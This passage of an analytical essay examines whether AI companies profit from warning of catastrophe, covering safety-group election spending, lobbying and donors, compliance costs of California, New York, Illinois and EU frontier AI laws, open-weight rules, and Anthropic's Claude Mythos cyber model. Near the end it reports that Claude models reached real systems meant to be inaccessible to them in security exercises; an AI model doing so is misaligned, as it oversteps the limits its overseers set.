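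Both networks also made their money hard to follow. Public First paid for part of a campaign in a Colorado primary through another group, the Latino Victory Fund, and neither disclosed this before the vote, according to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, alleged in a complaint to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission, in the other network, had sent more than 90 percent of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, 2026).

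### Lobbying disclosures

Companies that lobby the federal government report their spending every quarter. Each report gives a total and lists the subjects and bills the lobbyists worked on, but it does not break down the total by subject or bill, or show whether the company supported or opposed a bill. Nobody can therefore calculate from the reports for 2025 and 2026 what share of their lobbying money OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta spent on rules about catastrophic risk.

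Anthropic's lobbying total would combine the cost of promoting its draft safety bill with that of any lobbying on export controls or government contracts. Google's and Meta's totals also cover subjects such as taxes, privacy and competition law. Trade associations file their own reports, which do not show how much each member contributed towards lobbying on a particular bill. We can infer from a rise in a company's total that it wants more from Washington, but to learn what it wants we still need letters, draft bills and the accounts of people who were in the meetings.

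### Who pays for the warnings

Groups that campaign about catastrophic risk depend heavily on a few rich donors, some of whom own shares in AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were early investors in Anthropic and have given large sums to efforts to prevent AI catastrophe.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), whose main funder is Moskovitz, was paying for fellows to work on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards distant dangers, which is the distraction claim, and towards licensing rules that suited the leading laboratories, which is the capture accusation. The arrangement gave the funder an unusual way to reach lawmakers, since a congressional office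 with no AI specialist may rely heavily on one whom somebody else pays. But the funding alone does not show that the funder chose the fellows' advice. A fair test would compare the bills from offices that had fellows with those from similar offices that applied for one and did not get one.

A stake in Anthropic also gives a donor mixed incentives on regulation. A shareholder might gain from a licensing rule that kept out Anthropic's competitors, but would lose if the government used that rule to block the release of an Anthropic model. If the donors mainly wanted to protect their shares, they would fund groups that advocate rules Anthropic could easily meet and avoid groups that want much stricter ones.

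The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strong safety laws, wrote in an appeal for donations that it had been "unable to get funding from traditional donors" and might have to close within 30 days. People who suspect the donors could say that they did not want strong laws, but the donors may equally have thought that the group was ineffective or that its demands would provoke a backlash. The group's failure to raise money from them fits poorly with the theory that rich believers in catastrophe pay for whatever campaign would bring the most regulation.

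When Public First began, the New York Times linked it to Moskovitz, to the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and to Anthropic's Jack Clark. A representative told Gizmodo that neither Moskovitz nor his philanthropic organisations were funding it. The denial may well be true, but Public First Action does not publish a donor list that would confirm it. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calls this ironic for a group that wants AI companies to be more open.

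Transformer has a possible conflict too. When it investigated Build American AI, Leamer replied that Open Philanthropy and similar organisations fund Transformer's staff and are on "an ideological crusade" against American leadership in AI. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* prints the complaint and links to a full list of the publication's donors. The possible conflict matters more for how Transformer interprets donors' motives than for its spending totals, which readers can check against the FEC filings.

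### Why the money does not reveal the motive

The spending is hard to reconcile with the idea that "the industry" wants everybody to talk about extinction. OpenAI's president helped fund a campaign against a candidate who helped write a frontier safety law, while Anthropic's chief executive helped fund the network that supported him. The companies also seem to have disagreed about whether to spend on elections at all. Neither network reports a gift from Google, although Google employees appear in the filings.

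Amodei's gift is some evidence against the hype accusation, since it might help produce binding rules. It is weaker evidence against the capture accusation, because a firm seeking regulatory capture would also support pro-regulation candidates. The stricter RAISE Act that Bores wanted would have bound both Anthropic and OpenAI, but Anthropic may have expected to comply more easily.

Brockman's motives are no clearer. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes a mission statement in which Leading the Future opposes policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Brockman may sincerely believe that strict state laws would help China, and he also owns part of a company that such laws would restrict. A donation that went against the interests of the donor's own company, such as a large one from Brockman to Bores, would be much better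 evidence of the donor's motives.

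## Whom the laws cover and what compliance costs

Anyone can check part of the capture accusation by reading the laws. If AI companies have used fear of catastrophe to protect themselves from competitors, the rules that followed should cost OpenAI, Anthropic and Google little and their challengers a lot. By late 2026 three American states and the European Union had rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

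All four sets of rules cover models based mainly on the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The American laws impose most of their duties only on companies with large revenues, while the EU's rules have no revenue threshold.

| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | About 10^23 for basic duties, 10^25 for the heavier ones |
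| Yearly revenue for full duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | No threshold |
| Main duties at the top tier | Publish a safety framework and risk summaries | The same, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Test the model, reduce its risks and secure it against theft |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
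| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California column follows the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The New York column follows the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amendment that brought the RAISE Act close to California's law. The Illinois column follows the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU's thresholds and duties come from the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and its fines from the Commission's *Article 101*.

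The American laws centre on the safety framework, a document in which a developer must describe how it handles ten subjects. These include how it tests for dangerous abilities, when it uses outside evaluators and what it does about risks from using its models internally. The developer chooses its own standards, but the state can fine it for breaking them.

The fines are tiny for the largest companies. A $1 million fine is 0.002 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, while the EU could fine the same company $1.5 billion. California's legislators first proposed a maximum of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's first version allowed up to $30 million for repeat violations. Lowering the fines helped the companies that the laws cover in full and did not burden smaller ones.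 This fits the accusation that large companies obtained weak rules better than the accusation that they obtained rules that keep out competitors.

### Which companies the thresholds catch

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are clearly large enough for the full American duties. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also pass the revenue test, which includes affiliates' revenue, so their coverage depends on whether they have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Companies often keep that figure secret. New York must publish a list of the large developers that register, which should settle some of these cases. Registration is open, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

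A startup is unlikely to cross the computing threshold by accident. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million, excluding staff. At the same prices, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 would cost about $14 million, and reaching its threshold of 10^23 about $140,000. The EU's heavier duties can therefore apply to a well-funded startup that the American laws would not cover. A provider can try to persuade the Commission that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, but the provider must make the case.

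A company that trains a model above 10^26 operations but earns less than $500 million has light duties in all three states. It must publish a short report listing its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions. Most companies would put these on a product page anyway. It must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and in California and Illinois it must protect whistleblowers. But the civil penalties in the table apply only to large developers, so the attorney general could not use them against a small developer that failed to publish its report.

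New York's change of threshold matters for the capture accusation because it helped the kind of challenger an incumbent might want to slow down. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the original bill covered models that used more than $100 million of computing, whatever the developer earned. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product would have had the full duties under that bill, but the final law's revenue test exempts it from them.

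A revenue test also delays the duties of fast-growing companies. The test is based on revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer that earns $400 million in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028 would not have the full duties until 2029.

### A cost of $10 million

The usual argument that regulation favours incumbents is about fixed costs. Suppose that complying with a safety law costs a developer $10 million a year, whatever its size. The table shows this cost as a share of revenue, first if the law applies to all developers and then if it applies only to those with revenue above $500 million.

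| Yearly revenue | No exemption | Only firms above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| $500 million | 2% | 0%, but 2% after one more dollar |
| $10 million | 100% | 0% |

Without an exemption, the smallest company would spend all its revenue on compliance. The threshold removes that barrier for any company that can enter the market and stay in business on less than $500 million in revenue, such as one that trains models for a particular industry.

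The $500 million revenue threshold only delays the burden for a company that has to grow past it to compete with OpenAI. Just above the threshold, the same compliance bill takes up a hundred times as large a share of revenue as it does at a company with $50 billion in revenue. If both have profit margins of 10 percent before compliance, the smaller company loses a fifth of its profit and the larger one loses 0.2 percent. The smaller company then has less money for research.

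The jump at the threshold also gives a company a reason to stay below it. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $50 million in sales to earn back the $10 million. A company whose revenue triples every year would add that much in about a month. A slower-growing one might put off a product launch, or license its model to a larger company instead of selling it directly. Legislators could avoid the problem by phasing in the duties as revenue rises.

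Revenue can be a misleading measure for startups, though, because many of them spend investors' money. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the most computationally intensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and that on this trend the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A startup that raised $1 billion for such a run would spend 1 percent of it on our imaginary compliance bill, even if its revenue was only $10 million. The price of chips and staff would keep out far more competitors than the bill.

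### Published estimates

The $10 million figure is an assumption, and probably a high one for a duty to write and publish documents. At a software developer's rate of $91.14 an hour, it would pay for more than 50 people working full time for a year. The published estimates are mostly for other laws, so they are only a rough guide.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites the best-known European estimates, which say that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17 percent to development costs. These figures come from a 2021 study by the Centre for European Policy Studies for the European Commission, and from a critical report that the Center for Data Innovation, a pro-technology think tank, based on that study. They cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring software, and the upper figures assume that a company starts with no quality-management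 system. They do not measure what compliance costs a company that trains a general-purpose model.

California has official cost estimates for its privacy regulations, which cover cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S* adds up the components to a first-year total of about $3.4 billion across all businesses. One component would cost each business $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year, equivalent to 240 to 360 hours of a developer's time. The study assumed that later years would cost 15 to 30 percent as much.

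Another version of the same essay, *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". It uses ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, prompted to act as compliance officers, to estimate the hours that complying with the privacy rules and a federal reporting rule would take. This is a quick way to see how much the answer depends on assumptions, but chatbots have no experience of compliance work, such as getting several departments to agree on a document, and their estimates may largely repeat what others have written.

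Fees in New York and Illinois will provide some actual figures on compliance costs. Both states divide the regulator's costs among large developers "pro rata", without defining the basis for each share. If an office costs $10 million a year and five companies pay equal shares, each pays $2 million. That is 0.004 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion and 0.4 percent for one just over the revenue threshold. Shares based on revenue would make the percentage the same for every company. A company trying to burden smaller rivals would prefer equal shares, so it matters how these offices write their fee rules.

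Independent audits will probably cost more than publishing a framework, because auditors need access to unpublished records and staff time to explain them. Costs would rise again if legislators also required a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a model is safe enough to release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) responds to the concern about cost by saying that only well-resourced developers would have to pay. This is reasonable for today's leaders, but it applies to future challengers only if they are also rich.

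### Do the laws damage startups?

When Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, he also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from Andreessen's firm a16z, similarly argues that many bills, including proposals in California and New York, raise compliance burdens even for small developers with no ties to those states.

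This is mostly wrong as a description of the three frontier laws. A startup that builds a product on Claude or on a downloaded model has not trained anything with 10^26 operations, so it has no direct duties. California defines a frontier developer by how much computing the company itself has used, which appears to exclude someone who downloads a very large model and adjusts it. The EU says that a company modifying a model becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. SB 53 also provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, that could help people who cannot afford their own, though it depends on future funding.

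The definitions in these laws put nearly all of the compliance burden on the incumbents in frontier AI, whereas the R Street Institute predicts that incumbents will use their influence to define legal categories so that the burden falls on other firms. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point", even though AEI is usually suspicious of regulation.

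Sacks has a stronger case if he means all state AI legislation. R Street counts more than 1,500 AI-related bills in a year, and many concern how companies use AI in hiring, lending or conversations with children. A ten-person startup selling hiring software may well have to comply with those. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that rules on uses can be as onerous as rules on models, and often much more so. So startups generally have more to fear from laws about present harms than from laws about catastrophe, and a frontier developer that wanted to burden application companies would do better to campaign about present harms such as lending discrimination.

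The frontier laws can still affect startups indirectly. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* says that the law does not directly regulate most companies, but that they may feel its effects when customers examine their suppliers. A bank might require every AI vendor to supply a framework like the one OpenAI has to publish. The $500 million exemption would not help, because the requirement would come from the bank's contract. A startup could often pass on the documents of the company whose model it uses. A small developer with its own model would have to write some, though it could copy the structure of the large companies' published frameworks.

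The thresholds may also come down. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary. Every year a state department has to recommend whether to update the definitions, though only the legislature can change them. The National Law Review advises companies to expect the definitions to expand. If computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross 10^26 operations without any amendment, and the revenue threshold will be the main protection for small ones. Dickinson argues that laws written for a particular technology go out of date and entrench incumbents. A fixed number of operations is a good example of such a rule, though California's yearly review is a partial remedy.

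Lawyers disagree about how much trouble the differences between state laws cause. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the three laws are substantially harmonised and amount to a national standard. The definitions of catastrophic risk are almost identical, and a company can meet all three reporting deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when someone's life is in immediate danger. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's regulator can write further rules, which could make the laws diverge. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* mentions similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Each new state law would add legal and paperwork costs, mostly for companies that can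 easily afford them.

### What happened after the EU's data protection law

The frontier laws are too new and cover too few firms for anyone to measure their effect on competition yet. The closest case with good data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations handle personal information and which the EU began to enforce in May 2018. Economists have studied whether it helped the largest technology companies.

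In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these vendors fell by 15 percent for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent. Most of the increase came from vendors that handle personal data, and from the growing relative shares of companies owned by Google and Facebook.

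This could happen even if Google's compliance costs were no lower than anyone else's. A website that worried about sharing data with too many companies had to drop some, and Google was hard to replace. The bank in the earlier example might likewise buy only from AI companies its lawyers recognise.

By the end of 2018, however, the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had disappeared, though they persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators had scrutinised most. The wider reversal suggests that some website operators had panicked and then relaxed when large fines did not follow.

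The evidence on apps is more worrying. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave the store and new app launches to fall by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how people choose apps and developers decide whether to release them, they estimated that consumers' benefits from apps fell by about a third in the long run.

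The loss of new apps matters more than the exits, because many apps that leave a store have few users, while nobody knows in advance which new apps will become popular. But the estimate depends heavily on comparing the store before and after the law. Most apps were available in Europe, so there was no large group of similar apps unaffected by the law, and other changes to the store could have contributed to the difference.

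The GDPR also differs from SB 53 in its treatment of small companies, the difference that matters most here. It applies to a one-person app developer as well as to Google, with only minor relief for small organisations, like the no-exemption column in our example. Its maximum fine is 4 percent of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, enough to frighten a small company. The American frontier laws exempt small developers from nearly all the duties and every civil penalty in the table. The EU's rules for general-purpose models are more like the GDPR. Their maximum fine is €15 million until a company's turnover exceeds €500 million, after which it rises with turnover, so a company with €10 million in turnover could in theory be fined €15 million.

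The GDPR evidence therefore shows what a frontier law might do if legislators removed the exemption, or if customers imposed the duties by contract. It gives little support to the claim that SB 53 has already damaged small firms. Researchers could test that claim by checking whether investment in startups that train their own models fell after the laws passed, compared with investment in startups that build on other companies' models.

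### Open-weight models

A revenue threshold does not protect the developer of an open-weight model from every kind of rule. A company with enough money can meet expensive duties, but some duties become impossible to meet once other people have copied the model.

| Duty | Closed model on the developer's servers | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|
| Test it and publish the results | Possible | Possible, if done before release |
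| Watch for misuse | The developer can inspect requests | Only on copies the developer hosts |
| Correct a dangerous fault | One update can reach every user | Old copies remain in use |
| Withdraw it | The developer can end access | The developer can remove only its own download page |
| Shut it down | The developer can stop the servers | Copies elsewhere keep running |

Users can also train a downloaded model to ignore its safeguards, so an open-weight developer has to consider what the model could do without them. A rule that treats open-weight and closed models differently need not be protectionist, because the risks do differ.

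SB 53 avoids most of the duties that would be impossible for open-weight developers. The law covers their models because its definition of deployment includes giving people a model to copy and modify. But a developer can write its framework and publish its risk assessments before release. The duty to describe cybersecurity applies to "unreleased" weights, so a company does not have to guard weights it has given away. Developers must report incidents they discover. An open-weight developer will discover fewer because it cannot see what most users are doing, so this duty is lighter for it than for OpenAI.

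The revenue threshold favours these developers too, because a company that gives its models away earns less from them. A Chinese laboratory that published an excellent free model and earned less than $500 million would be exempt from the framework and the fines. Meta, Google and Alibaba would not be, because revenue from their other businesses counts toward the threshold. Anthropic backed SB 53 and says it proposed an early form of the exemption, which is some evidence that it was not trying to suppress free substitutes for Claude.

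The EU is stricter. It excuses providers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, but only if they do not make money from the model and they publish its parameters, architecture and instructions for use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption ends for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and their providers must reduce risks, track serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Protection from theft makes little sense for a model that anyone can download. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, which an open-weight provider could do only in part.

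A shutdown requirement would sharpen the conflict. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Governor Hochul said in September 2026 that New York could require an AI "kill switch". The effect would depend on the wording. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, so an open-weight developer could have complied. A law that required developers to be able to shut down every copy would in effect ban them from releasing the weights of any model it covered.

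OpenAI and Anthropic would probably gain most from a ban on open-weight models, because customers who now use free models would have to switch to paid ones. Google and Microsoft would also gain, but Nvidia might lose business because it sells chips to people who run open models. Application companies would lose their cheapest supplier and much of their bargaining power with the others. A limit on Chinese models alone would divide the gains differently, because some users could switch to American open-weight models.

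### Licences and bans

Legislators have not adopted the proposals that best fit the capture accusation. On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should create an agency to grant and revoke licences for developing AI above a certain level of capability. He also called for safety standards and independent audits. Later that month, Microsoft proposed licences for developers of highly capable models and for the data centres that run them.

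A licensing requirement can keep out a competitor far more effectively than a duty to publish documents. Suppose an agency takes six months to decide, and a new laboratory spends $50 million a month on staff and computing. The wait costs the laboratory $300 million, thirty times the yearly bill in our example, while it has nothing to sell. OpenAI could keep selling its existing models while it waited for permission to release the next one.

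Six days after the hearing, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. This exemption would have protected small developers well behind the frontier, but not a challenger about to catch up with OpenAI, which is the competitor a capture strategy would target. The testimony fits the capture accusation better than anything in the state laws does, though someone who sincerely thought models above the threshold might kill everyone could also want to require licences for them.

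None of the three states requires permission based on safety. New York and Illinois come closest, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. But neither law lets the regulator reject a developer as unsafe, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day in both. Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC* that the federal draft of June 2026 also relied on audits after training instead of a veto over release. If Altman's testimony was part of a plan to obtain a licensing system, the plan had failed by the end of 2026.

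OpenAI made its clearest request for protection from a substitute in March 2025, against DeepSeek. In its submission to the White House on a national AI plan, OpenAI asked for limits in the United States and allied countries on Chinese models that violated users' privacy or created security risks. The privacy argument is strong for DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to DeepSeek, but much weaker for a downloaded model on an American server, which need not send anything to China. OpenAI released its own open-weight models that August, so by then it did not oppose open release in general.

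On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the chairs' examples. These companies like the models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

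A government has a reasonable motive for such a rule, because a model can contain a hidden flaw that tests miss. The rule would also send some business to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whether or not that was the intent. But support for American open models would give those three more competition, and DoorDash could keep using a Chinese model for work unrelated to federal contracts. The chairs base their case on national security and dependence on China, as OpenAI did in 2025.

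## How investors, customers and governments responded

The laws passed so far give the leading laboratories little protection from competitors. If these firms have profited from warning of catastrophe, the gains must have come mainly from investors and customers, or from government favours that don't require a new law.

### What analysts told Axios

In September 2026, in the week of Coxon's resignation, Axios asked people who follow AI companies whether talk of extinction worried investors. Mandeep Singh, head of technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, thought such talk might help the companies. He argued that if models are powerful enough to threaten humanity, spending on AI will no longer be optional for businesses and governments, because they will need it to defend themselves. Singh said this kind of publicity is "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the round of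 meetings in which a company presents itself to investors before listing its shares.

The others in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* were less enthusiastic. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said the end of civilisation did not usually come up in meetings. The investor Paul Kedrosky said opinions varied, and that some people feared the talk would prompt the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute everyone else's. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried more about ordinary accidents, such as the faulty software update that wiped out a good part of CrowdStrike's market value.

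All four gave opinions without offering data. Singh's argument also works better for some dangers than for others, because a bank can buy AI to protect itself from hackers who use AI but can't buy protection from extinction. Investors have a reason to ignore extinction whether or not they believe the warnings, since nobody would be left to collect on a bet that it would happen. Sarma's answer therefore does not show that investors think the warnings are false.

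### Claude Mythos

Singh's argument would apply best to a warning about hacking, and Anthropic had issued one five months earlier. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

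Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could fix their own software and open-source code before attackers had similar tools.

The announcement can be read as marketing. It contains benchmark scores and a price list as well as a warning, and a product that only a few dozen organisations may use sounds desirable. Anthropic promised free usage worth up to $100 million at list prices, little more than its average daily revenue in the first half of 2026. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced. The New Republic made the same charge about Anthropic's warnings in general. On the day Axios reported Anthropic's prediction that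 AI might soon build its own successors, the Financial Times reported that the company hoped to raise tens of billions of dollars more and reach a $1 trillion valuation.

The restriction also did not last long. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) notes that this was just over a week after the company had filed confidentially to list its shares. But Fortune had revealed the restricted model's existence in March, after a data leak, so Anthropic did not choose when the public first learned of it. In April Anthropic had said that its eventual goal was to let people use such models safely at scale. Fable 5 does not respond to requests about security, biology or chemistry, according to *Behold Mythos!*, while the unrestricted version, Mythos 5, went only to vetted partners.

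### What the tests found

If the warning was hype in Vinsel's sense, it should have exaggerated the model's abilities. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on exercises that required breaking into a system and retrieving hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

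No one was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* therefore concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems, but leaves open whether it could break into well-defended ones. This conclusion is narrower than Anthropic's claim but does not contradict it.

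Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, credited Mythos with finding 271 bugs in one version of Firefox and rated 180 of them as highly severe, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026). Mozilla had no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in its own browser. Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, but the two searches may have differed in length and cost, so the ratio between the two counts doesn't measure how much the model improved.

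The best evidence on what happened afterwards comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). It uses public records of software vulnerabilities to compare 13 large American organisations that had Mythos with technology firms in China and Russia, which Anthropic does not serve. Relative to those firms, the organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix them. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent before the launch.

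Anthropic chose who got the model, and the Chinese firms operate under different disclosure rules, so this was not a clean experiment. Mosk also cannot tell whether users installed the repairs. Still, a model whose abilities were mostly publicity would not have produced such an increase. The fall in exploitation is harder to interpret, because a sceptic could say that the feared wave of attacks never came, and Anthropic could reply that the restricted release was meant to prevent it. *Deviant Machines* (2026) later confirmed the models' abilities in a less flattering way, describing several security exercises in which Claude models reached real systems that were supposed to be inaccessible to them.

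Mythos is therefore a poor example of criti-hype, since the claim was largely true. The claim may still have been effective advertising, because true claims can sell products. The case is also weak evidence about warnings of extinction, because nobody can check those by counting browser bugs.

### Why the sales figures do not settle it

Customers wanted the model. By June the early partners had used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would get access. In October the company turned the restrictions into a permanent scheme with three levels of access for security professionals.

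Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times what it had been a year earlier, but most of that period came before the Mythos announcement. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that revenue had already grown twelvefold during 2025. Customers who came after April had also read about a much better product. A manager who bought Claude because it found 271 bugs in Firefox was responding to its capabilities, and might have bought it just as quickly if Anthropic had announced it without warning of its dangers.

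To isolate the effect of the warning, researchers would need sales data for a product that had not changed. They could take companies that had no access to Mythos and compare their orders for Anthropic's older models in the weeks around 7 April with their spending on OpenAI's models. If orders for the older Claude models rose, the announcement had made the whole brand more attractive. The cause could still be admiration for Anthropic's engineering instead of fear, so researchers would also want to examine a similar advance announced without a dramatic warning.

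OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might work for that comparison if its launch was quieter. In February the AI Security Institute estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. But Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on an American government test of how well models exploit flaws, while GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, so a better product could explain faster sales at Anthropic.

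The share prices of security companies are no easier to interpret. Investors were already treating Anthropic's launches as threats to these companies in February. A model that finds flaws cheaply may replace some of what they sell, but fear of attackers with similar models may bring them more customers. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were also launch partners, so if their shares had held up better than those of security companies without access, their free use of Mythos could have been the reason. A fall across the whole industry would suggest that investors believed in the product, but it would not show that they had responded to the warning.

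Mosk did find that independent researchers who earn money by reporting flaws to software companies lost some of their business. After the launch, those who had worked only on the code of firms with Mythos reported 57 percent fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

### Penalties from Washington

Anthropic's conflict with the American government began before the Mythos announcement. In February 2026, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

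Courts have disagreed about the designation. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company told investors that, whatever the outcome, the dispute might lead customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

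These losses do not belong in B, the backlash against warnings of catastrophe. A laboratory that had never mentioned extinction would also have lost the Pentagon's favour by refusing the same uses, and agreeing to them might have preserved that favour even for a laboratory that talked about extinction every day. The refusal is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up business for a principle, but the principle concerned surveillance and weapons, which the company's critics on the left also care about.

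The June export controls are more closely connected to the Mythos warning. Bullock describes a change in the White House after April. Officials had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI, but the president then issued an executive order for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test models' hacking abilities before release. Some officials also considered compulsory licences like those for new drugs. Lori Trahan said the announcement had helped persuade her to support the Great American AI Act. The chair of the Federal Reserve warned the heads of the largest banks about Mythos, and the governor of the Bank of England said it might "crack the whole cyber risk world open".

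The warning, together with a model that could demonstrate the danger, changed how governments behaved. The export controls made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 three days after it went on sale, so Singh's customers who have to buy AI for defence could not buy it. The controls applied to Anthropic's models and not to OpenAI's, whereas the capture accusation implies that Anthropic should have gained at its competitors' expense.

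Anthropic's warnings probably explain only part of the loss. Bullock writes that a particular vulnerability motivated the order, and officials would probably have learned what Mythos-class models could do from their own tests. The earlier quarrel with the Pentagon may also have made the administration less patient. But Anthropic had told officials that models like this were a threat to national security, which made it easier for them to treat one as such. If Amodei hoped to frighten officials into protecting his company, he misjudged them. A licensing law could still favour Anthropic, because the company would have more experience of government testing than a new competitor.

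### Testing the accusations with share prices

Share prices offer a way to study warnings without asking anyone's opinion. In an event study, researchers compare what a share did around an announcement with what it would otherwise have been expected to do. The usual calculation is

AR = R − (a + b × M)

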